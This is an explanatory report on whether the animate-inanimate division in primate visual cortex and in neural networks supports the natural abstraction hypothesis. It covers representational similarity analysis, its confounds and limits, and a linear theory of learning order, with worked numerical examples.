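# Animacy as a First Division in Brains and in Neural Networks

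## The question and the background it needs

Animacy is the property that separates animals and people from other things. In humans and monkeys, brain areas that support object recognition respond differently to pictures of animals and of lifeless objects, and neuroscientists often call this contrast the first division in how the brain organises what we see. Some artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, show a similar contrast. A few writers take this agreement as a sign that the division belongs to the world itself, so that any capable learner would arrive at it. That claim goes far beyond the agreement, and the argument for it has several steps, any of which could fail.

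Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, showed the same 92 photographs to two monkeys and four people. Each photograph showed a single object: a human or animal face, a body or body part, a natural object such as an eggplant, or something artificial. The monkeys saw each picture for 105 milliseconds, with no gap between pictures, while electrodes recorded neurons firing. The people lay in a scanner and saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, with a pause of 3.7 seconds before the next. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze on one point, and the people had to spot colour changes in a small cross, so neither task involved sorting the pictures. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, ran the same photographs,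 plus four more, through a range of computer models of vision, including a large trained network.

To find out which photographs belong together for a person, a monkey or a network, researchers compare the activity the photographs evoke. Each photograph evokes a pattern across neurons or across the units of a network, and that pattern is its representation. If a horse and a parrot evoke nearly the same pattern while a horse and a hammer evoke very different ones, the horse and the parrot count as close. Researchers record the differences for every pair of photographs in a table, the dissimilarity matrix, and compare the tables. They compare tables because they cannot match the neurons of a person and a monkey one to one. Even two people do not have the same number of neurons, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out.

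Half of the photographs in the enlarged set showed animals or people, which makes a division by animacy easier to find. Later collections are broader. The THINGS database covers 1,854 kinds of object, and Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, recorded macaque neurons while the monkeys viewed more than 25,000 of its images. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses brain scans of three volunteers and 4.7 million similarity judgements from over 12,000 people. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran 22,248 THINGS images through 162 neural network models.

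### The visual areas

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the back of the head. From there, a chain of areas called the ventral visual cortex runs forward to the underside of the temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the temples and ears. This chain supports object recognition. Its early areas, V1 and V2, respond to simple local features such as edges at particular angles. Neurons further along respond to larger parts of the scene and to more complicated combinations of features.

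In monkeys, the last stage of the pathway is the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. It receives dense input from V2 and from a middle area, V4, and sends signals to regions that serve memory and to the frontal lobe (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025, *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*). The human counterpart is the ventral temporal cortex (VTC). Some authors, including Kriegeskorte and colleagues, also use "IT" for the human areas, but here IT means the monkey areas and VTC the human ones.

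Human VTC contains patches that each respond most to one kind of picture. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* describes a face region on the fusiform gyrus (a ridge on the underside of the brain), a region for written words beside it and a region for places nearer the midline. It reports that each region is in almost the same position from one person to the next. Animacy and the real-world size of objects are candidates for a larger-scale organisation that would span many such patches.

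### What scanners and electrodes record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygen content of blood. When neurons in a region become more active, they use more oxygen, and the vessels send more fresh blood than the neurons need. In sensory areas the percentage rise in blood flow is roughly two to four times the rise in oxygen use, so the blood in an active region ends up richer in oxygen. The scanner detects this change in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Those in the 2008 experiment measured about two millimetres on a side, and the main analysis used the 316 in each person's VTC that responded most strongly to pictures. *The Brain from Within* puts the delay in the blood response at three to six seconds, compared with milliseconds for a neuron's own signal, which is why the people in the scanner needed long pauses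 and the monkeys did not.

Two studies give reasons for caution when inferring neural activity from blood signals. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use directly in 40 volunteers who did mental arithmetic or recalled events from their own lives. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant fMRI change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. This mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions mostly outside visual cortex, and the tasks had little to do with recognising pictures. The finding therefore doesn't invalidate fMRI studies of VTC, but it is a good reason to want a second kind of evidence. A separate problem is that each voxel averages the activity of many neurons, which can behave differently. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations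 in inhibitory interneuron activity* describes recordings from a volume of 1.5 cubic millimetres in a resting macaque, in which the activity of some neurons rose with the local fMRI signal while that of their neighbours fell.

Electrodes supply that second kind. A fine metal tip placed close to a neuron detects the neuron's brief voltage pulses, or spikes, and researchers count them. In the monkey recordings, they averaged the spike rate over a 140-millisecond window that began 71 milliseconds after the picture appeared. This method is direct and fast, but its coverage is poor. The whole dataset contained 674 neurons from two animals, one hemisphere in each, while fMRI covers all of VTC at once.

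Recording from neurons in people requires surgery, so it is done only in patients who already have a medical reason for an operation. For *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024) recorded from three epilepsy patients who had small 96-electrode grids implanted for two weeks. Because such recordings are rare, most knowledge of human VTC comes from fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygenation, while most knowledge of macaque IT comes from the spikes of neurons. An apparent difference between the species can therefore result from the difference in methods. *Triple-N Dataset* addresses this problem by combining both methods in macaques, with recordings from more than 30,000 visually responsive units in five animals, using 1,000 images that people had already viewed in a scanner.

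### Networks, layers and training

An image network takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, one set for each pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers *x* from the layer before it and computes *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The network learns the weights *W* and offsets *b*, while *f* is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without *f*, extra layers would add nothing, because two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single weighted sum.

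In a convolutional network, the type used in the 2014 comparison, the early layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and units in later layers draw on increasingly large areas. VGG-16, a widely used network of this type, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. The last layer gives the network's guess at a label. The numbers that a layer produces for a photograph correspond to a pattern of firing in the brain, but a researcher can read them exactly, without having to measure blood flow or use electrodes. The researcher does have to choose which layer to analyze. Mahner and colleagues chose the next-to-last layer for their main analysis and then checked three earlier depths, since a division that is prominent at one depth may be faint at another.

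Before training, the weights are usually random. Training gradually adjusts them to reduce a measure of error, and the kinds of training differ in where that measure comes from.

In supervised training it comes from people. The network in the 2014 comparison learned from 1.2 million photographs, each with a label for the object in it, and its error was the mismatch between its guesses and those labels. In self-supervised training the signal comes from the data alone. One common recipe cuts two crops out of the same photograph and trains the network to give them similar patterns, and to give crops from different photographs different ones. Nobody tells the network what a dog is. Some models sit in between: they learn to match photographs with their captions, so nobody has sorted the pictures into categories, but human words still shape the result. (The "unsupervised" models in the title of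 the 2014 paper belong to an older generation, and their behaviour is a poor guide to that of recent self-supervised networks.)

Generative models learn to produce new data like the data they trained on. Many image generators learn to remove random noise from photographs, and can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text. Both usually take their training signal from the data, so strictly speaking they are self-supervised. This report names them separately because, unlike with a recognition network, researchers can watch an output form and ask when it becomes an animal.

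### From agreement to a claim about the world

The natural abstraction hypothesis, from AI alignment research, holds that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much simpler than the system itself. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds and learning machines will come to use approximately the same ones.

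Brains and neural networks are an obvious place to look for support. In *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, Jan points to reported similarities between artificial networks and brains, and to neurons tuned to lines at a particular angle, which biologists have found in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. But these neurons form a pinwheel pattern across the cortex in only some mammals, and Jan concludes that species share broad principles, while the details depend on anatomy, ancestry and way of life. Animacy is among the broadest visual distinctions, so it should be a favourable case.

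Set out in full, the argument from animacy has five premises:

1. Visual cortex divides objects by animacy first.
2. What it separates is animacy, and not a property that merely accompanies animacy.
3. Artificial networks make the same division first.
4. The systems reached the division independently.
5. Agreement among independent learners is best explained by structure in the world.

So animacy is a natural abstraction, and its case supports the general hypothesis.

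Experiments like the one with the 92 photographs bear on premise 1. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen report "broad consensus" that the animate-inanimate distinction is the first principle of organisation in VTC. "First" could mean the largest difference between patterns, the earliest in the response to a picture, the earliest in a child's development or the coarsest on the map of the cortex. Each meaning needs its own measurement, and a result on one does not apply to the others.

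Recordings alone cannot establish premise 2, however many there are, because animals differ from objects in many ways at once. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the regions that respond to faces also prefer warm colours, curved shapes and the centre of the visual field, while those that respond to scenes prefer straight edges and the periphery. Pictures that vary the candidate features independently can help. Bougou and colleagues used 54 images that crossed six categories with nine shapes, so every category came in every shape. Thorat and colleagues separated looking like an animal from seeming to have thoughts and feelings. A dolphin and a trout, for example, look about equally like animals, but people credit the dolphin with far more of a mind. If cortex turned out to sort by curvature, brains and networks might still match, but the match would reflect curvature rather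 than animacy.

The evidence for premise 3 comes from the layers of trained networks, and it has to cover more than one kind of training. Language models need a separate test because they don't process photographs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the verb, with one verb suggesting that an animate noun will follow and the other an inanimate noun. About 500 nouns of each kind serve as possible continuations. The animate nouns all refer to people, such as "officer" and "farmer", so a model could do well on this test with a concept of personhood that excludes animals such as dogs. It is debatable whether that is the "same division" as the one in the photographs.

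Premise 4 concerns the histories of the systems being compared. Two systems can have identical dissimilarity matrices because one copied the other or both copied a third. Humans and monkeys share ancestors and much of their anatomy. Networks learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people wrote, and in supervised training people also supply the categories. The useful evidence comes from comparing models that differ in one respect at a time. The 162 models of Mahner and colleagues vary in design, training goal and training images, so researchers can examine whether any of these explains what the models share. Networks with random weights provide a further check because nothing they show can have come from learning. But choosing among existing models cannot remove human influence from the data.

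The remaining premise, premise 5, is the inference itself, and the evidence for it has to distinguish between explanations that predict the same agreement. Learners might share a summary because the structure of the world makes it stand out. They might also share it because they face similar data and similar pressures, in which case it is only a convergent abstraction, and learners with other data or other needs would do without it. Or the agreement might come partly from how similarity is measured. A dispute of this kind already exists over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that networks grow more alike as they grow larger. Mahner and colleagues cite critics who found that the width and depth of a network can inflate the usual measures of similarity. The most informative test would change the data or the task, leave the world as it is, and check whether the division remains.

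The way researchers chose animacy weakens the last step, from animacy to the general hypothesis, and no experiment on animacy can fix this. They looked for animacy in networks because they already knew it was prominent in the brain, so it supports a general rule less strongly than a case chosen without that knowledge would.

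## How representational similarity analysis compares a brain with a network

Researchers cannot match a brain with a network unit by unit, just as they cannot match two brains neuron by neuron. A network unit has no counterpart in anatomy, and when training starts from different random weights, even two networks of the same design develop different units in the same positions. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that there is nothing to correlate without a shared coordinate system.

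Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares dissimilarity matrices. The distances in these matrices have an obvious pairing, since the dog-hammer distance in the brain corresponds to the dog-hammer distance in the network.

The drawback of this convenience is that the distances contain no information about where a neuron sits or what it responds to, and quite different populations of neurons can produce the same distances (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019, *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*). A region with a few neurons devoted to animals can have the same dissimilarity matrix as a region where thousands of neurons each respond slightly more to animals.

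### From responses to a score

The analysis starts with one pattern per picture. For voxels, researchers first estimate the size of the blood response by fitting the noisy scan with a model of the expected response. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the usual fitting method can put spurious structure into the brain's matrix.

Researchers next calculate a distance between each pair of patterns. A common choice is the correlation distance, *d* = 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two patterns across neurons, voxels or units. It is 0 when the patterns rise and fall together, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exact opposites. It does not depend on the overall strength of a response, so the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are at distance 0. Some researchers prefer the ordinary straight-line distance, which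 is about 3.7 for these two patterns.

A set of *n* pictures has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 92 photographs have 4,186. The dissimilarity matrix holds the distance for each pair. It is symmetric about its diagonal, so the comparison uses only one half.

Researchers then correlate the brain's distances with the network's, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when both systems put the pairs in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because blood flow may distort the distances between neural patterns in ways nobody has modelled, and a distortion that preserves the order of the distances doesn't change their ranks.

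Researchers sometimes compare the brain's matrix with one that represents a hypothesis, rather than with a network's. For animacy, the hypothesis can be a matrix with one low value for pairs on the same side of the animate-inanimate boundary and one high value for pairs that cross it. Spearman's ρ can overrate such simple matrices. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, it scored two crude category matrices of this general kind above the matrix that had generated the data. Kendall's τ-a, a rank correlation that counts how many pairs of distances fall in the same order in both matrices, scored the generating matrix highest.

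To check that a score is more than luck, researchers shuffle the picture labels on one matrix many times and count how often the shuffled version scores as high.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of VTC would not score 1, because scans are noisy and people differ. The noise ceiling is an estimate of what such a model would score on the same data. Nili and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone's matrices. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own noise. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average, which underestimates the ceiling because the average is then based on less data. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses the same two bounds.

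The ceiling can be low. In *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) note that the best correlations between brain and network in Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's 2014 comparison were below 0.2, but the lower bound of the ceiling was only about 0.15 to 0.2. A score therefore has to be judged against its ceiling. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam divide the score by the lower bound and square the result to get the share of explainable variation that the network captures. With a score of 0.15, the network captures (0.15/0.20)² = 56% of that variation if the lower bound is 0.20, but 6% if it is 0.60.

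Reaching a low ceiling is weak evidence that a network matches the brain, since a better experiment could raise the ceiling and expose differences that noise had hidden. In their own scans, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam averaged over blocks of pictures from one category, which gave much higher ceilings. With pictures of real-world objects, none of the 14 networks they tested reached the ceiling in higher visual areas.

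### A worked example with four objects

Suppose a researcher measures the distances between a dog, a snake, a rope and a hammer in a brain and in a network. These numbers are invented but are possible correlation distances. Rank 1 marks the closest pair.

| Pair | Brain distance | Brain rank | Network distance | Network rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog-snake | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
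| dog-rope | 0.90 | 6 | 0.90 | 5 | 1 |
| dog-hammer | 0.85 | 5 | 0.95 | 6 | 1 |
| snake-rope | 0.70 | 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 |
| snake-hammer | 0.80 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 | 0 |
| rope-hammer | 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With *m* = 6 pairs and no ties, Spearman's formula gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × 10 / (*m*(*m*² − 1)) = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71.

That would be an impressive score for real data, but it doesn't show whether the two systems divide the objects in the same way. One way to find out is to turn each matrix into a tree.

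Average-linkage clustering builds the tree from the bottom up. It joins the two closest objects into a group, then repeatedly joins the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group. The last join gives the top split of the tree.

In the brain data, the dog and the snake join first, at a distance of 0.30. The rope and the hammer join next because they are 0.40 apart, while their average distances from the dog and snake group are 0.80 and 0.825. The two groups join last, at an average distance of (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.80)/4 ≈ 0.81, so the top split of the tree separates animals from things.

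In the network, the snake and the rope join first, at a distance of 0.20. The hammer is on average 0.60 from that group and the dog 0.75, so the hammer joins next. The dog joins last, at (0.60 + 0.90 + 0.95)/3 = 0.82. The top split therefore separates the dog from the snake, the rope and the hammer.

So a rank correlation of 0.71 is compatible with different top splits. A much lower correlation is also compatible with the same top split. A second network could, like the brain, have dog-snake and rope-hammer as its two closest pairs, but with the order of those two swapped and the order of the other four reversed. Its tree would have the brain's top split, yet its correlation with the brain would be only 0.37. The correlation gives every pair the same weight, while the top split can depend on one or two of them. The first network's top split differs from the brain's because of the snake, which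 is near the dog in the brain and near the rope in the network.

The first network also distinguishes animals from things. Its average distance is 0.55 for pairs on the same side of the animacy boundary and 0.69 for pairs that cross it, compared with 0.35 and 0.81 in the brain. A study that tested only for a difference between animals and things would find one in both systems and miss that the network's first division is a different one.

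Multidimensional scaling, the other common way to display a matrix, places the objects on a flat map so that the distances between them match those in the matrix as closely as possible. The brain's map would have two tight pairs with a wide gap between them. In the network's matrix, the distance from dog to rope is 0.90, but the distances from dog to snake and from snake to rope add up to only 0.80. Correlation distances can do this, but on a flat map the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third, so the network's map can only be approximate.

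A more serious weakness of trees is that clustering produces one from any matrix, even one of random numbers. Nili and colleagues note that clustering also assumes that there are categories to find. A map doesn't make that assumption, so it is a useful check on whether the groups in a tree are really separate. Both displays are descriptive, so neither can show that a split would appear again with new pictures or people.

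### The result depends on the pictures

The choice of pictures can change whether the brain and the network agree on the top split. Without the snake in the example, both trees separate the dog from the rope and the hammer. Without the dog, the brain's tree separates the snake from the rope and the hammer, while the network's tree separates the hammer from the snake and the rope. The rank correlation is 0.50 in both cases.

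The correlation also depends on the mix of pictures. The 96-picture set in the 2014 comparison was half animate and half inanimate, so 2,304 of its 4,560 pairs, or 51%, cross the boundary between the two. If only ten of the 96 pictures showed animals, 19% of pairs would cross it. An even split gives the boundary close to its largest possible influence on the correlation.

Khaous and Wisniewski measured the effect of such choices in a case where the right answer is known independently. They compared 27 representations of speech, mostly from neural networks, with the acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. The gap between trained models and simple sound features, which was the effect of interest, was 0.0545. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of vowels from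 five to twenty-eight changed it by only 0.005. Adding more pictures of the same sort therefore does not solve the problem.

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam showed people photographs of real things, such as cats and chairs, and artificial objects they had never seen before. Three of the 14 networks matched early visual areas up to the noise ceiling for the real things, but none did for the artificial objects.

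These results limit the conclusions a score can support, but the score is still useful. In the vowel study, the ranking of models held up under the different choices, although the ranking of languages did not. Comparing several models on one set of pictures is safer than comparing scores from different sets, but a claim about vision in general needs sets with different kinds of pictures.

### Different features, same matrix

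*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) raises the deeper objection that two systems can produce matching matrices while responding to different properties of the pictures. This can happen when the properties are confounded, meaning that pictures close in one are also close in the other. A balloon and a light bulb are both shiny and round, while a dog is neither, so a system that measures shine and one that measures shape would both group the balloon with the bulb, apart from the dog.

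Researchers have shown that two networks can have a high RSA score even when they recognise objects in different ways. They added one pixel to every training photograph, in a position that depended on the category. They chose the positions so that the distances between pixels mirrored the distances between categories in an ordinary network. The networks trained on these photographs learned to classify them by the pixel rather than the object, and their accuracy fell to about chance when the pixel was missing. On pictures with the pixel, their RSA score with the ordinary network came close to the ceiling.

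They then did the same with brains. For macaque IT, they used 3,200 images in eight categories and a white five-by-five-pixel patch. When the patch's positions followed the monkeys' matrix, the trick network scored as high as a network with normal training.

The last experiment bears directly on animacy because it used the human data for the 92 photographs. This time the researchers placed the pixels according to the category hierarchy rather than the brain's matrix. In one arrangement, pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the picture and pixels for animate ones near the bottom, with people and animals to the left and right. These networks matched human VTC as well as a normally trained network did. Random positions gave a significantly lower score.

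One objection is that the researchers planted these confounds. Dujmović and colleagues accept that their experiments do not show that confounds produced the scores in earlier studies. But they argue that natural pictures make this likely, since dogs and cats resemble each other in colour, texture and outline more than either resembles a ship. New pictures can expose a confound of this sort, since the networks trained with the patches had low scores with macaque IT when the patches were removed.

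A second reply, which Dujmović and colleagues discuss, draws on the philosophical view that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations. On this view, two systems with the same distances between representations represent the same things, whatever features they use, so the trick network does share the brain's representation. This defends RSA but gives up the conclusion most people want from it. The trick network has an animate-inanimate division only because someone encoded it in the pixels, so we can't learn anything about what animals have in common from the network's agreement with the brain.

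### Easy features take up more room

The remaining objection is that RSA gives most weight to whatever makes the patterns differ most, which may not be what the system relies on most. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Representation biases*, drawing on experiments that three of them had published in 2024.

They trained a small network to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about each input. One was easy, requiring only a weighted sum of the inputs. The other needed a harder rule, such as "yes if exactly one of these two inputs is on". The network learned both perfectly and answered correctly on new inputs. Yet in its next-to-last layer, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation between patterns and the hard one for about 5%.

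This imbalance also affects RSA. A network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task, and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks.

The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned early keep their advantage. It narrowed when the researchers trained networks on the hard task first. The gap also arises because a network can compute a complicated rule in several ways that produce different patterns, which spreads the hard feature's variation over more dimensions.

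Animacy could be such an easy feature. If so, it would stand out in both brains and networks even if each relied just as much on other, less visible distinctions. Lampinen and colleagues offer this as one possible reason so many systems seem to converge. They also give a more hopeful one, that efficient learners face constraints that push them towards the same representations.

Their objection also applies to the noise ceiling. The ceiling counts every difference between people as noise, but some of those differences may arise because their brains carry out the same computation in incompatible formats. A model could then reach the ceiling without doing something that every brain in the study does.

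The large differences are real. The easy feature affected the small network's answers, and the two networks that looked alike shared a computation. But the experiment shows that a feature can account for most of the variation without being the one that matters most.

Conversely, RSA can give low scores to systems that do the same job. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed simplified networks without the function *f* between layers. They proved that matching matrices reliably indicate that networks compute the same function only when further constraints on the network force a unique matrix. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a partial remedy for networks that perform well on hard tasks: much of their apparent disagreement comes from activity irrelevant to the task, and removing that activity restores the agreement. A low score is therefore evidence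 that two systems' distances differ, but poor evidence that the systems compute different things.

### Remedies

When researchers suspect a particular confound, they can build a matrix for it and use partial correlation to estimate how well brain and network agree once that matrix is held fixed. Write *B* for the brain, *N* for the network and *C* for the suspected confound:

ρ(*BN*, given *C*) = (ρ(*BN*) − ρ(*BC*)ρ(*NC*)) / √((1 − ρ(*BC*)²)(1 − ρ(*NC*)²)).

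The same formula can test whether animacy itself explains a match. In the four-object example, let *C* be a matrix with 0 for pairs on the same side of the animate-inanimate boundary and 1 for pairs that cross it. *C* correlates at 0.83 with the brain and 0.41 with the network. Holding *C* fixed changes the brain-network correlation from 0.71 to 0.73, so the agreement does not depend on animacy. It arises mostly because both systems put the dog further from the rope and the hammer than they put the snake.

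Partial correlation can remove only the features that researchers have measured. A more direct approach, though a difficult one, is to choose pictures in which the suspected features vary independently, such as animals and objects with matching shapes. In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used a set of 32 pictures meant to separate shape from animacy, but people's judgements of shape and category still correlated at 0.48, so the researchers also needed partial correlation. In their other set, of 54 pictures, the correlation was 0.006.

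Image generators let researchers vary pictures on a larger scale. In *Unveiling core, interpretable image properties underlying model-brain similarity with generative models*, Rong, Conwell and colleagues (2024) produced variants of photographs that kept chosen information and changed the rest. The match between AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and higher visual cortex stayed stable as long as the variants kept the meaning of the scene, even when their structure changed substantially. This result counts against a confound as easily disrupted as a single pixel, but not against features that accompany the meaning, such as fur.

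Linear prediction predicts brain responses directly, without the matrices. For each neuron or voxel, researchers fit weights *w* so that a weighted sum of the network's units, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*, matches the measured response as closely as possible. They then test the weights on new pictures. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, notes that this gives useful units more weight, whereas RSA takes the network's pattern as it is. Linear prediction needs much more data, though, and confounds remain a problem, since a feature that merely accompanies animacy can also predict a neuron's response.

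The freedom to choose weights is also a drawback when the question is which division comes first. A network in which animacy accounts for a tiny part of the variation might still predict a neuron that responds more strongly to animals well, because the fit can magnify that part. Linear prediction is therefore better suited to testing whether a network carries any information about animacy. The dissimilarity matrix preserves the size of the animate-inanimate difference relative to all the others.

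## What it means for a division to come first

Divisions can be ordered by size or in other ways, so people who call animacy the first division could mean any of at least six things.

| Meaning | The first division is the one that... |
|---|---|
| Top of the tree | separates the last two groups to join when researchers cluster the patterns |
| Largest component | lies along the direction in which the patterns vary most |
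| Earliest learned | a child or a network masters soonest |
| Earliest in the response | shows up soonest in brain activity after a picture appears |
| Coarsest on the map | splits the cortex into the largest territories |
| Earliest settled | a generative model fixes soonest while it produces an image |

Even the top two rows can give different results, although both are computed from the same patterns. Suppose four animals all evoke one pattern, four tools all evoke another, and the two patterns are 4 units apart. A ninth picture, of a cloud, evokes a pattern 5 units from the midpoint between those two, at a right angle to the line joining them, which puts it 5.4 units from every animal and every tool. Average-linkage clustering joins the animals to the tools at 4 and adds the cloud last, so this one picture determines the top split, which separates it from everything else. The direction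 of greatest variation, called the first principal component, depends on all nine pictures, and it still runs from animals to tools and accounts for 59% of the variance.

Neither the tree nor the components depend on where the neurons sit, so position on the cortex is a separate question. The largest difference also need not appear first. A faint difference between bright and dark pictures could appear in the response before a strong difference between animals and things, because brightness takes less processing to extract. Likewise, an image generator could fix the position of the main shape before it determines whether the shape is a dog or a boulder.

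For order of learning, there is a mathematical theory that predicts a link with size.

### Why a network learns strong distinctions early

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network receives the identity of an item, *x*, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as flying. The weights *W*₁ connect the items to a middle layer, and the weights *W*₂ connect that layer to the properties. There is no function *f* between them, so the prediction is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. A single set of weights could compute the same thing, but it would learn differently.

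The network's training data amounts to a table of which items have which properties. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks the table into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast between items, such as animals versus plants, with the properties that distinguish them, such as moving or having roots. The mode's singular value, *s*, measures how strongly the contrast and the properties are associated across the whole table.

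Let *a* be the strength with which the network currently expresses a mode. It starts near zero and ends at *s*. When training starts from small weights, *a* changes according to

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The *a* outside the bracket comes from having two layers. Each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights, so a mode that has barely begun grows slowly. Early growth is exponential, at a rate of 2*s*/τ, and strong modes therefore pull away from weak ones. A mode that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its final strength after a time

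*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε).

The logarithm changes little from one mode to the next, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

With a single set of weights, the equation is τ d*b*/d*t* = *s* − *b*, where *b* is the mode's current strength. Every mode covers the same fraction of the distance to its final strength in the same time. The animal-plant distinction can be just as strong in the data and end up just as large as in a deep network, but the network doesn't learn it before weaker distinctions. A network learns larger distinctions earlier only because of its depth.

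Saxe and colleagues modelled hierarchical data by letting each property pass down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of changing along each branch. Items that diverged recently therefore share more properties than items that diverged long ago. In such data, broader distinctions are stronger, meaning they have larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns them first. It separates animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. This sequence is called progressive differentiation. Timothy Rogers and McClelland had already seen it in simulations of a more complicated, nonlinear network, but could not prove why it happened.

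### A worked example with canary, salmon, oak and rose

The four items that Saxe and colleagues use for illustration, with seven properties, are enough to do the calculation by hand. All four items grow. The canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Plants are alive but count as inanimate, so in this set the animal-plant contrast is also the animate-inanimate division.

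To compute the squared singular value of that contrast, we give each animal a weight of ½ and each plant a weight of −½. For each property, we add the weights of the items that have it and square the sum, then we add up the squares. Moving contributes 1, having roots 1, growing 0, and the four individual properties ¼ each, for a total of 3. If all four items have a weight of ½ instead, growing contributes 4, moving and having roots 1 each, and the individual properties ¼ each, for a total of 7. That mode is the strongest, but it doesn't divide the items because they all have the same weight. The contrasts within the pairs, canary against salmon and oak against rose, each have a squared singular value of 1.

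The singular values are the square roots: 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. With ε = 0.001, the network needs 3.0τ to learn what all four items have in common, 4.3τ to separate animals from plants and 6.9τ to separate the items within each pair. At 2.5τ, the animal-plant contrast has reached 77% of its final strength, but the canary-salmon contrast has reached only 13%. In a network with one set of weights, both would have reached 92%.

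At 2.5τ, the deep network hardly distinguishes a canary from a salmon. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises to about 0.38, because half of the animals in its training data fly, and falls back to 0 once it learns to tell the two apart. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors with young children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

Now suppose that the rose is yellow, like the canary, and that the salmon and the oak are both a dull grey-brown. If someone adds hue, brightness and saturation to the table as separate properties, the canary and the rose have three more properties in common, and so do the salmon and the oak.

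| Contrast | Squared singular value, 7 properties | Learning time | Squared singular value, 13 properties | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (common to all four) | 7 | 3.0τ | 13 | 2.3τ |
| Canary and salmon against oak and rose (animal-plant) | 3 | 4.3τ | 3 | 4.3τ |
| Canary and rose against salmon and oak (colour) | 1 | 6.9τ | 7 | 3.0τ |
| Canary and oak against salmon and rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 1 | 6.9τ |

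Colour is now the first division. It is the largest component and the earliest learned. It is also the top split in the tree, because the canary differs from the rose in four properties and from the salmon in eight. Nothing about the animals or the plants has changed, and the network learns to separate them exactly as early as before. With *k* colour properties for each pair, the squared singular value of the colour contrast is 1 + 2*k*. One property per pair would have tied it with the animal-plant contrast and two would have put it ahead, so the decision to list brightness and saturation as separate properties determined which division came first.

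Where a division is measured also matters, though in this network it changes only the division's share of the variance, not its rank. In the original table, the animal-plant contrast accounts for 60% of the variance in the predicted properties, leaving aside what all four items share. In the middle layer of the trained network, it accounts for 46%, because variance there is proportional to *s* rather than *s*².

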